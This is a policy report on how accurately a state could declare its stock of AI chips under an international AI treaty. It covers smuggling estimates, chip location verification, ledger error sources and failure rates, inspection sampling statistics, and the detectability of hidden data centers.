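At the end of 2025, China had about 1.12 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. If its government honestly declared only those, it would omit the smuggled chips, which make up 37 percent of the country's computing power at Epoch AI's central estimate and between 21 and 59 percent across the range. The government could find some of them by asking their owners. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so owners have less reason to hide them from their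 own authorities, though they might still hesitate if the list were going to American inspectors. China's customs service has also recorded some of the servers, even if its records do not show which chips were inside.

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that Malaysia planned tighter rules (Fortune, 2025). In June, after The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers to build AI models, the Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports (Fortune, 2025). US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The chips in those data centers would belong in Malaysia's declaration whoever was renting them, because a baseline records where chips are.

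### Rules on checking a chip's location

No US rule yet requires location verification for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September.

The leading method for locating a chip uses the cryptographic key inside it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only its own key could have produced, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. A server in Singapore could not receive a reply from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, in less than 26 milliseconds.

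Researchers have built basic software for locating H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which is optional and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to write the software and $2.5 to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected to a network, so it cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship. A determined evader might also be able to defeat it.

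Timed replies would test the correctness of a national baseline better than its completeness. Inspectors could confirm that a declared chip was roughly where the state said it was, but they could not get a reply from an undeclared chip without first contacting it. The bill would also apply only to exports, and by Epoch's customs estimate nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is inside the United States.

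## How much error to expect in an honest AI chip baseline

A government could start a list of the AI chips on its territory from owners' ledgers and makers' sales records. Several researchers have proposed such a census, but they disagree about how complete it would be and describe its completeness in words rather than percentages.

### What the census proposals expect

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are the most confident, expecting a census of existing AI chips to reach "very high coverage relatively easily". Their main proposal is to give each chip a tamper-resistant companion processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. Existing chips have no such processor, so governments would need a list of them, which they suggest compiling from makers' records and any existing government registries.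 They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips, house them in a limited number of large data centers, and have to keep records under export controls.

Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the point about concentration is well supported. The point about records is weaker, because US export rules do not require most owners to keep an inventory log. Aarne and Petrie also accept that perfect coverage would be hard, partly because a government could press companies to falsify their records. They think the unlisted computing power could fall to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics chips.

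Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more cautious. To their knowledge, nobody has centrally tracked the millions of AI chips that already exist, and they expect the first count to be difficult. They think governments with enough political will could locate "a significant fraction" of the chips. They consider new chips much easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Part of their caution comes from assuming a state that would spend billions of dollars on cheating, so an honest state's census should locate a larger share.

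Small owners are the main difficulty in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require owners to report any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100 and clusters of 16 in the second year. They would never register single chips. The schedule assumes that a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, so governments would find most chips quickly but take longer to find most clusters. The draft calls for makers' sales records from "the previous few years" to show who has failed to report, which would not help with older chips.

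*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines a system of chip accounts based on nuclear accounts. Each state would tell an international body the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and keep the list up to date. Data-center chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker says inspectors would have to accept some margin of error at each step, but warns that the margins must not add up to too much.

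Governments have little experience from which to estimate that total. The European Union's AI law and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both relied on companies to report how much computing power they used. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither set up an independent way to check those reports. Cloud companies' billing records show which chips their customers use, but each company's records cover only its own data centers, so they leave out chips that firms keep on their own premises.

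No published estimate of the error rate in a chip census appears to exist, so this report makes its own. It concerns an invented state that has exactly one million AI chips on its territory on the count date and buys another 500,000 a year. The state is honest and has no smuggled chips, though for China, smuggled chips alone could outweigh everything else in the estimate. The government first asks every owner for a copy of its ledger and adds up the entries.

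### Chips that nobody has installed yet

Suppose a new chip spends six weeks in transit or in a warehouse before staff install it, and that owners add it to their ledgers only then. On the count date, six weeks' worth of purchases will be missing from the list:

500,000 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 58,000 chips, or 5.8 percent of the stock

Both assumptions are guesses, but we can check the delay against the backlog at one company, CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, of which about 23,000 (4.4 percent) were waiting for installation. CoreWeave had acquired about 270,000 chips during the year, so the backlog was a little over four weeks' purchases. Six weeks is reasonable for a whole country, because CoreWeave's backlog may not include chips still on their way from server builders.

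An omission of 58,000 chips is large by the standards of the proposed treaties. When Baker estimated the cost of inspections, he assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. The invented state could leave that many chips off its list by mistake.

### How often chips fail

A ledger also becomes inaccurate when chips leave the inventory and nobody removes them from the ledger. Published failure rates for data-center chips differ by a factor of more than sixty, mostly because they measure different things.

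| Chips | What the rate counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,056 at a supercomputing center in Illinois | Chips that staff replaced | 0.45% |
| About 32,000 in a recent training job | Interruptions traced to a chip or its memory | 3.3% |
| 16,384 H100s training Meta's Llama 3 | Interruptions traced to a chip or its memory | 9% |
| A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 | All failures | 17.5% |
| 18,688 in the Titan supercomputer, 2012–2019 | Time until a chip failed | about 30% |

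The Titan figure comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that includes a rate at which computing equipment wears out. Titan's chips lasted 2.8 years on average, but they date from 2012, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. The rate for the hypothetical cluster comes from an estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) that 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or 17,520 failures a year.

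Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculated the 9 percent from Meta's account of training Llama 3. In 54 days, faults in the chips interrupted training 148 times and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. At that rate, 16,384 chips would have about 1,490 interruptions a year.

A newer and larger training job had a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the chips themselves caused 214 interruptions, including 155 caused by faults in the chips' memory. The memory faults caused 22.9 percent of all interruptions, which implies a total of about 677. If each server held eight chips, the job ran on about 4,000 servers and had about 9.2 interruptions a day, so it took about 74 days to reach 677. The 214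 chip faults would then amount to 3.3 percent of the chips per year. Faulty processors were once the leading cause of interruptions in this job, until the operators fixed specific faults and began isolating malfunctioning chips.

An interruption does not necessarily mean a lost chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of error logs from 1,168 chips at the Illinois center with the 0.45 percent replacement rate. Staff there cleared many serious errors by resetting the chip or restarting the server. In one case this took 23 hours, and the chip stayed on site throughout.

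*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. That would be 24 to 60 percent a year, which is far too high for permanent losses of chips and presumably covers other equipment too. Many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, which is more relevant to a baseline. A chip sent back to its maker may stay on the owner's list while it is away, and the maker may return a different one.

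The 3.3 percent rate is the most suitable for the invented state, because it is recent, comes from a large cluster and counts only faults in the chips. It may still be too high, since some of the faulty chips probably went back to work. If owners take three months to remove failed chips from their ledgers, a quarter of a year's failures are wrongly on the list at any time:

1,000,000 × 3.3% × ¼ ≈ 8,000 chips, or 0.8 percent

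Assuming a round 5 percent a year gives 12,500 chips, or 1.25 percent. The lowest recent rate, 0.45 percent, gives about 1,100 chips, and Meta's 9 percent gives 22,500. All three figures are much smaller than the number of chips waiting for installation.

The calculation assumes that owners enter the replacement chips properly. If they forget to, the gross error doubles and the net error disappears.

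A rule that counted a broken chip until its destruction was certified could remove most of this error. A dead chip in a drawer would then be a correct entry, and only chips that had left without paperwork would cause errors. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that they can certify the destruction and prevent anyone from repairing the chips for use elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

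### Old chips and small owners

Owners also sell working chips. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that data centers typically replace their chips after about three years, which puts millions of used ones on the market. They bought 128 of Nvidia's V100 chips second-hand in 2024, for about $200 each, and built a working cluster from them. Nvidia's records would show the original buyers, not this team.

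Three years may be too short, however. Goedecke, a blogger who doubts that AI chips wear out quickly, notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. He also repeats an online commenter's claim that an academic cluster lost fewer than 20 percent of its chips in six years, or at most about 3 percent a year, but this is only an anecdote. If owners in the invented state sell 40,000 old chips a year and remove them from their ledgers three months late, then at any time 10,000 chips are on the sellers' ledgers but no longer in their buildings.

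Many of the buyers are small, and small owners are less likely to report. If small owners hold 60,000 chips and half of those go unlisted, the baseline will omit 30,000 chips. The unlisted share could easily be higher. In the first year of the European Union's data-center reporting rule, nearly two-thirds of the eligible sites reported nothing.

### Leases, definitions and typing errors

The remaining causes have no published rates that apply to chips, so the following figures are guesses.

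Leased chips can appear on two lists or on none. Suppose companies lease 200,000 of the million chips. If the owner and the customer both list 10 percent of these, the baseline counts 20,000 chips twice. If neither lists another 5 percent because each assumes the other will, the baseline misses 10,000 chips. Double counting is probably more common, because companies that run their business on rented chips tend to think of them as their own.

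Owners will also disagree about which chips the rule covers. Aarne and Petrie say a treaty would have to settle questions such as which chips matter for AI, whether to exempt consumer models, and what counts as a data center. They are fairly optimistic, since the US export rules of October 2023 seem to have covered the relevant chips. They would probably exempt consumer models, although Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically slower than its data-center chips. A company with gaming chips in its server racks would then have to decide whether they were consumer chips. I assume that owners leave out 20,000 chips that the rule covers and include 10,000 that it does not.

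Clerical mistakes should be rarer for AI chips than for shop stock, because a new chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and large owners keep databases of what is in each rack. At one retailer, 65 percent of stock records were wrong. I assume that clerks miss 0.5 percent of the chips and enter another 0.5 percent twice.

### The total for owners' ledgers

| Cause | Assumption | Missing from the list | Wrongly on the list |
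|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet installed | Six weeks' purchases | 58,000 | – |
| Small owners | Hold 60,000 chips, list half | 30,000 | – |
| Which chips count | 30,000 misjudged | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Leased chips | 200,000 leased; 5% on no list, 10% on two | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Clerical mistakes | 0.5% each way | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sold chips | 40,000 a year, removed three months late | – | 10,000 |
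| Failed chips | 3.3% a year, removed three months late | – | 8,000 |
| **Total** | | **123,000** | **53,000** |

The government would declare 930,000 chips, a net error of 70,000, or 7.0 percent. The gross error, which includes every wrong entry and not only double counts, is 176,000 chips, or 17.6 percent. Only the failure rate comes from published data, and the installation delay has been compared with one company's. The gross error would be 8.8 percent if every cause were half as large and 35 percent if every cause were twice as large.

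The direction of the net error depends heavily on when companies record chips. Suppose buyers list chips as soon as they pay for them, while server builders keep the same chips on their own books until installation. The 58,000 uninstalled chips would then be counted twice instead of not at all. The government would declare 1,046,000 chips, 4.6 percent too many, and the gross error would still be 17.6 percent. Two honest states with identical chip stocks could therefore make declarations that differ by 116,000 chips because their companies use different accounting rules.

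### Converting to H100-equivalents

The errors change size when the government converts its list to computing power. Suppose half of the million chips are H100s and the other half are newer chips 2.5 times as fast. The true total is then 1.75 million H100-equivalents.

The 58,000 uninstalled chips are 5.8 percent of the state's chips but 8.3 percent of its computing power, because they are all new and equivalent to 145,000 H100s. CoreWeave's backlog was similarly 4.4 percent of its chips and 8.3 percent of its computing power. Small owners' omissions are a smaller share of computing power than of chips, because small owners tend to have older chips. If all 30,000 of their unlisted chips are H100s, they are 3 percent of the state's chips but only 1.7 percent of its computing power.

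Entering the wrong model also changes the total computing power. If clerks record 10,000 of the newer chips as H100s, the total falls by 15,000 H100-equivalents. If they also record 10,000 H100s as newer chips, the chip count and total computing power are both correct, even though 20,000 entries are wrong.

The conversion rate matters more than either mistake. If another government rated the newer chips at 3 H100-equivalents instead of 2.5, it would get a total of 2 million from the same list, 14 percent more. A state can avoid this dispute by declaring the number of chips of each model and leaving the conversion to whoever uses the list.

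### Three ways of compiling the list

Besides adding up ledgers, the government could compare the number of chips of each model on an owner's ledger with the number that makers shipped to that owner, and ask about any difference. More thoroughly, it could require every site to list its chips' serial numbers on the same day, have staff count the chips in the racks, and compare the serial numbers with the makers' lists. The next table gives rough guesses at how much of each error would remain, in thousands of chips. Chips missing from the list are before the slash, and chips wrongly on it are after.

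| Cause | Ledgers alone | Ledgers and makers' shipments | Serial numbers and physical counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet installed | 58 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Small owners | 30 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Which chips count | 20 / 10 | 10 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| Leased chips | 10 / 20 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 0 |
| Clerical mistakes | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Sold or scrapped chips | 0 / 10 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 2 |
| Failed chips | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
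| **Total** | **123 / 53** | **46 / 36** | **16 / 5** |
| **Gross error** | **17.6%** | **8.2%** | **2.1%** |
| **Net error** | **7.0%** | **1.0%** | **1.1%** |

Chip makers' shipment records help most with uninstalled chips. A buyer whose ledger shows 9,000 chips when the maker shipped it 10,000 can explain that the other 1,000 are still in boxes. The comparison works less well for chips that passed through distributors and resellers, and it doesn't help with failed chips, because a maker seldom knows when a customer throws one away.

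The comparison makes the error for sold or scrapped chips worse. If an owner has properly removed chips that it scrapped or sold abroad, its ledger will again show fewer chips than the maker shipped. An official who trusts the maker's figure may put the scrapped chips back on the list. The table includes an assumed 5,000 chips restored this way, which raises the error from 10,000 to 15,000.

Serial numbers and physical counts cut the remaining gross error by about three-quarters, from 8.2 to 2.1 percent, but the net error hardly changes. As in the warehouse example, removing the wrong entries leaves less to offset the omissions that remain.

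A physical count need not take much labor. A million chips would fill 125,000 servers of eight chips each. At two minutes per server, scanning them all would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. Counting the chips over a network would be quicker but would miss any out of service. Cui and colleagues found that the average server at the Illinois center was available 99.5 percent of the time. At that rate, about 5,000 of the million chips would be in servers that were down at any given moment.

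Counting does not help with owners the government does not know about. In the last column, small owners account for 8,000 of the 21,000 remaining errors, more than any other cause. Under Baker's design for international inspections, inspectors at declared sites would choose serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips, which tests for wrong entries. They would also choose chips in the server rooms and look for them on the list, which tests for omissions. Sites would have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that operators could not always claim to have just shipped the chip an inspector asked for. But inspectors cannot sample a room they do not know exists, so for unknown sites Baker relies on satellites, purchase records, human sources and inspections of suspicious places.

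### What carries over from plutonium

Three of the causes of the US plutonium gap would also affect chips. The most important is material that leaves without being properly recorded. Rocky Flats recorded less than a third of the plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho, and chip owners could be similarly careless about equipment they no longer want. According to Cao and colleagues, a V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026. Few companies will put much effort into tracking a $60 chip. A discarded chip may also be harder to recover than plutonium, since governments have no safety reason to dig up old electronics.

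Old records are a smaller problem for chips than for plutonium, because chips become unimportant much faster. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3 times a year, so all the chips that existed three years ago now provide less than 3 percent of the total. A state could lose track of many of these older chips and still have a fairly accurate total in H100-equivalents, though not an accurate list.

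How categories are defined can affect chip counts too, as it did for Japan's unused plutonium and the US list of data centers. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating which chips need oversight as the technology changes. Each new rule would add chips to the baseline or remove them, even if nobody had bought or sold any.

An AI chip baseline does not have the plutonium plants' measurement problems. The closest parallel to holdup is a chip in a storeroom or a server that is switched off, and anyone who enters the room can see it. Chip makers also know how many chips they shipped, whereas Hanford had to calculate how much plutonium it produced.

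Like plutonium measurements, chip counts can have systematic error, because a badly written rule can push every owner's count in the same direction. If all the owners in the invented state list chips only once they are installed, the 58,000 omissions do not average out across owners. A clearer instruction would correct them all at once, which is easier than recalibrating instruments at a dozen sites.

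The date of a count matters far more for chips than it did for plutonium. The invented state buys about 1,400 chips a day, so two companies that count a week apart could disagree about nearly 10,000 chips, or 1 percent of the national stock. By 1994, US plutonium production had ended and the stock was hardly changing, so a week's difference would not have mattered.

### Why 2.5 percent is the wrong figure to copy

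The 2.5 percent figure from the US plutonium account is not a suitable error margin for chip declarations. It is an inventory difference, not an estimate of how wrong the declaration was, and the plutonium sites already had fifty years of accounting records. A state making its first chip declaration has no national book inventory until it builds one from makers' shipments, and the error in its declaration will depend on how well it builds that inventory.

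The 2.5 percent plutonium figure is also a net error, so overcounts and undercounts can cancel out. A chip list with the same net error could have a gross error of 3 percent or 20 percent. The plutonium figure is not typical of nuclear accounts, since the difference in the US uranium account was 0.4 percent.

The 2.5 percent plutonium gap is close to the 2.1 percent gross error in the last column of the table only by coincidence. Most of the plutonium gap probably came from waste that nobody could measure well. The errors in the chip estimate come mainly from installation delays, unknown owners and disagreements over definitions, and most of those depend on how the government compiles its list. In the example, an honest state that only added up its owners' ledgers would be wrong by 7 percent, nearly three times the plutonium figure. The same state would be wrong by about 1 percent if it also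 compared the ledgers with chipmakers' shipments.

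## How large a discrepancy inspectors should accept

Inspectors need to decide how large a discrepancy to accept between a declaration and what they find. Too low a limit would condemn honest states, while too high a limit would let a cheat pass off hidden material as error. If inspectors had objected to any plutonium difference above one significant quantity, or 8 kg, the US difference of 2.8 tonnes would have been 350 times the limit. A limit of 2.5 percent would have cleared the United States, but a dishonest state with the same accounts could then have hidden enough plutonium for 350 bombs.

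At a plutonium plant, accountants base the acceptable discrepancy on the measurement error they expect. A count of chips has no measurement error, so inspectors would have to start from the number of wrong entries they would expect in an honest list.

### Checking a sample of the list

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, states report which data centers house AI chips, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If a fraction *p* of the entries is wrong and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

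chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of entries are wrong and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Checking 300 entries works almost as well for a list of ten million chips as for a list of ten thousand.

The same calculation shows why inspectors should not treat a single wrong entry as a violation. If they did, an honest state whose clerks got 1 percent of entries wrong would fail 95 percent of the time. With one wrong entry per thousand, it would fail about a quarter of the time. To limit its risk of failing to 5 percent, it could have no more than about 170 wrong entries in a list of a million.

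Inspectors do better if they check more chips and allow some errors, for example by checking 500 and objecting only if they find 10 or more wrong entries.

| Wrong entries in the list | Chance of objection: 300 checked, no errors allowed | Chance of objection: 500 checked, up to 9 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 78% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 3% |
| 2% | over 99% | 54% |
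| 3% | over 99% | 93% |

With the second rule, inspectors would rarely accuse a state that has 1 percent of its entries wrong and would usually catch one that has 3 percent. They would catch a state with 2 percent wrong about half the time. To separate 1 percent from 2 percent, they could check 2,000 chips and object if they found 30 or more errors. They would then falsely accuse a state with 1 percent wrong about 2 percent of the time and catch a state with 2 percent wrong about 96 percent of the time.

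The limit of 10 errors is fair only if honest lists have errors in about 1 percent of their entries. By the rough estimates for the invented state with a million chips, a list compiled from owners' ledgers and makers' shipments would have errors in 3.6 percent of its entries and would almost always fail. A list based on serial numbers and physical counts would have errors in about 0.5 percent and would almost always pass. Negotiators therefore have to agree on how states compile their lists before they can choose a tolerance.

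The calculation also assumes that inspectors draw chips at random from the whole country, while in practice they would save on travel by checking many chips at a few sites. Suppose a state has 100 sites of equal size, and inspectors check 50 chips at each of 10 sites. If the state has secretly moved all the chips out of three sites, 3 percent of its entries are wrong, but the inspectors have only a 27 percent chance of visiting any of the three. Checking 10 chips at each of 50 sites would raise the chance to 88 percent, but an honest state that had forgotten to update the list for one closed site would then fail half the time. Errors that all come from one site are easy to investigate, so a failed test is better used to start an inquiry than to prove a violation.

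A state could hide 100,000 chips in an undeclared building and still pass every inspection, so inspectors need a separate limit for missing chips. Clerical error rates do little to help set that limit.

### Finding a violation before it matters

Arms-control negotiators have long considered verification adequate if inspectors or intelligence agencies would discover a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. One extra missile in a force of thousands would change little, so a treaty could survive if inspectors missed it. The IAEA's significant quantity is a much stricter limit because a state's first bomb matters a great deal.

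The standard leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for AI, describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

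For AI, Daley wants inspectors to be able to detect "consequential cheating" early enough for other states to act. Detection would come too late if a state had already finished a banned training run and copied the model. He recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach.

A 2.5 percent tolerance does badly by this standard. Applied to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, it would allow about 505,000 to go missing. That is 31 times the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3, and nearly as many as the 550,000 H100-equivalents xAI owned at the time. Training clusters have grown since then, but so has the world's stock. If the stock had reached 50 million by September 2026, the same tolerance would allow 1.25 million to go missing.

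Time matters as well as size. Four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, which is 10²⁴ in the strictest and 10²⁷ in the two loosest. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Assuming that it achieves half of that in practice, as Scher and colleagues do when they price training runs, the time a hidden stock would need to reach a limit is:

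time in seconds = limit ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵)

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 505,000 | 33 minutes | 5.5 hours | 23 days |

These times are underestimates for the larger stocks, because chips working together on one model spend part of their time waiting for each other. But 505,000 hidden H100-equivalents could still exceed the loosest limit within weeks, probably before an annual inspection. The first row helps explain the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach 10²², above which the draft requires approval and monitoring.

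A percentage tolerance also gives states with more chips more room to cheat. By Epoch AI's estimates of where the chips are, a tolerance of 2.5 percent would cover about 364,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 50,000 in China. China would have little reason to accept this, since 364,000 hidden H100-equivalents are equally dangerous whatever share of the American total they represent. A fixed allowance of 50,000 for both countries would solve that problem, but the United States would then have to account for its chips to within about 0.3 percent.

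The danger also depends on where the missing chips are and who controls them. Suppose an honest state overlooks 500,000 H100-equivalents at 5,000 sites, each belonging to a different company. The government could not use them for a secret training run without first finding, taking over and connecting them. A single undeclared building with that many chips would draw about 500 megawatts, and a government could not plausibly have overlooked it.

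Scattered chips can still be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train a model across many sites, so that 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a state determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors who found several unlisted sites would therefore want to know whether the sites had a common owner and how much data could pass between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, because answering users' questions requires far less outside communication than training does.

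The ledger may also list chips that the owner cannot produce. The owner may have scrapped them without updating the ledger, or may have sent them to a secret site. A cheat could hide diverted chips by recording them as scrapped, much as a thief in a plutonium plant could hide stolen material by recording it as waste.

### Can the leftover be made small enough?

Researchers disagree about how much computing power would remain unaccounted for once a treaty was in force. Aarne and Petrie expect a chip census to leave only a marginal amount unlisted. For listed chips, Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting*, in which the owner records what its chips have done and inspectors check the records, for instance by re-running some of the work. The owner then shows that the chip-hours not covered by the records are too few for a violation.

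Whether a discrepancy is small enough to accept depends on the limit in the treaty. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for all but 1 percent, the remaining 8.8 million chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 3 percent of the loosest proposed limit but more than 30 times the strictest. Compute accounting also works only for chips that inspectors already know about.

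Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic because they concentrate on the chips inspectors do not know about. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The first two should remain feasible even if small numbers of chips become dangerous. Inspectors can shut down a monitored site, and governments could halt production if they lost track of it, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a smaller site is harder to tell from an ordinary building.

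- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. These look odd beside a building of about 2,000 square meters, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.
- At 1,000, it can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

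Electricity records do not solve the problem, because hundreds of data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, as do some cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

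There is little evidence for the 10,000 figure. It comes from one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The researchers acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also point out that governments that track all new chips need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins.

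However, that single search may have to find smaller and smaller stocks. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a task that requires 100,000 H100s today would require 10,000 in about two years. A treaty that starts with a comfortable margin between the number of chips a task requires and the smallest site inspectors can find would lose that margin within those two years, unless it also restricted research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

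How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what governments fear. If they want to prevent any state from building an AI system with a particular dangerous ability, a hidden stock becomes more useful each year, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If they mainly fear that a rival will get ahead, an old hidden stock matters less as the declared stock grows, because developers with more computing power can use the better algorithms too.

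Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. They argue that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors visiting every large data center would waste most of their time and might ask to enter classified sites for no reason. New chips come from only a few factories, which inspectors could watch. They still want governments to monitor both chips and data centers, and they think searching for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

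The argument is strong for new chips but weaker for a baseline, which mostly covers chips that left the factory before anyone was tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten use their guess of about a million untraced chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Many of those chips almost certainly belong to ordinary small owners, but a million is about twice the 505,000 that a 2.5 percent tolerance would allow. Public information alone is therefore not yet enough to show that the number of untraced chips is marginal.

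Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask how much governments should worry if inspectors can verify 80 percent of a state's hardware perfectly and the other 20 percent not at all. They think the answer depends on why the states made the agreement, and note that no past agreement has been perfectly verifiable. An unverified 20 percent would be far too much for the strict limits in the draft treaties. It might be acceptable in a treaty meant mainly to give each side early warning of the other's largest projects, if the unverified chips were old or widely scattered.

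### How existing regimes handle corrections

Inspectors can be stricter about small discrepancies if a state has a way to explain them before anyone accuses it of cheating. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous findings, roughly from least to most severe.

1. Inspectors ask the state for clarification. Some arms-control treaties have a standing commission of experts from each side who settle such questions in private.
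2. They concentrate on the suspicious site or organization, for example by checking a larger sample of its chips.
3. They use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows, with the state's consent.
4. In an emergency, they demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate.
5. The other states impose part of a penalty.

When a result is unclear, the IAEA often has the plant's physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive. Recounting chips would be much easier. At the scanning speed assumed for the invented state, ten people could check a site with 100,000 chips in a little over a week.

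Governments also amend declarations voluntarily, and a careless amendment can create new doubts. Japan's correction to its plutonium accounts made 640 kg of old plutonium look new, and the US update double-counted some of the plutonium buried in Idaho. A state that finds 10,000 forgotten chips should report both when they arrived and when it found them, and leave the original figure visible. Inspectors could then compare the arrival dates with the maker's shipping records.

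How other governments treat corrections also affects whether states make them. If every correction is taken as an admission of cheating, officials who discover a forgotten storeroom will be tempted to keep quiet. If corrections have no consequences, a cheating state can hold chips back and declare them only when inspectors get close. One compromise is to accept corrections freely for a fixed period after the baseline, then treat volunteered corrections more leniently than those that follow an inspection. Baker and colleagues' partial penalties would help against a state whose repeated small, ambiguous errors add up to a large violation.

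About once a year, the IAEA carries out a *state evaluation*, in which its analysts combine the state's reports, inspectors' measurements, and other information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A plant's inventory listing is only one item in this comparison. In South Africa, for example, operating records and interviews helped inspectors judge whether the remaining gap was innocent.

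Evidence from outside the inspection can help distinguish cheating from honest error. Suppose that one state in 20 cheats and has 3 percent of its entries wrong, while the rest are honest and have 1 percent wrong. If inspectors check 500 chips in each state and object if they find 10 or more errors, about 39 percent of the states that fail will be honest. Suppose analysts also find unexplained electricity use in half of the cheating states and in 5 percent of the honest ones. Among states that fail the inspection and also have unexplained electricity use, only about 6 percent will be honest.

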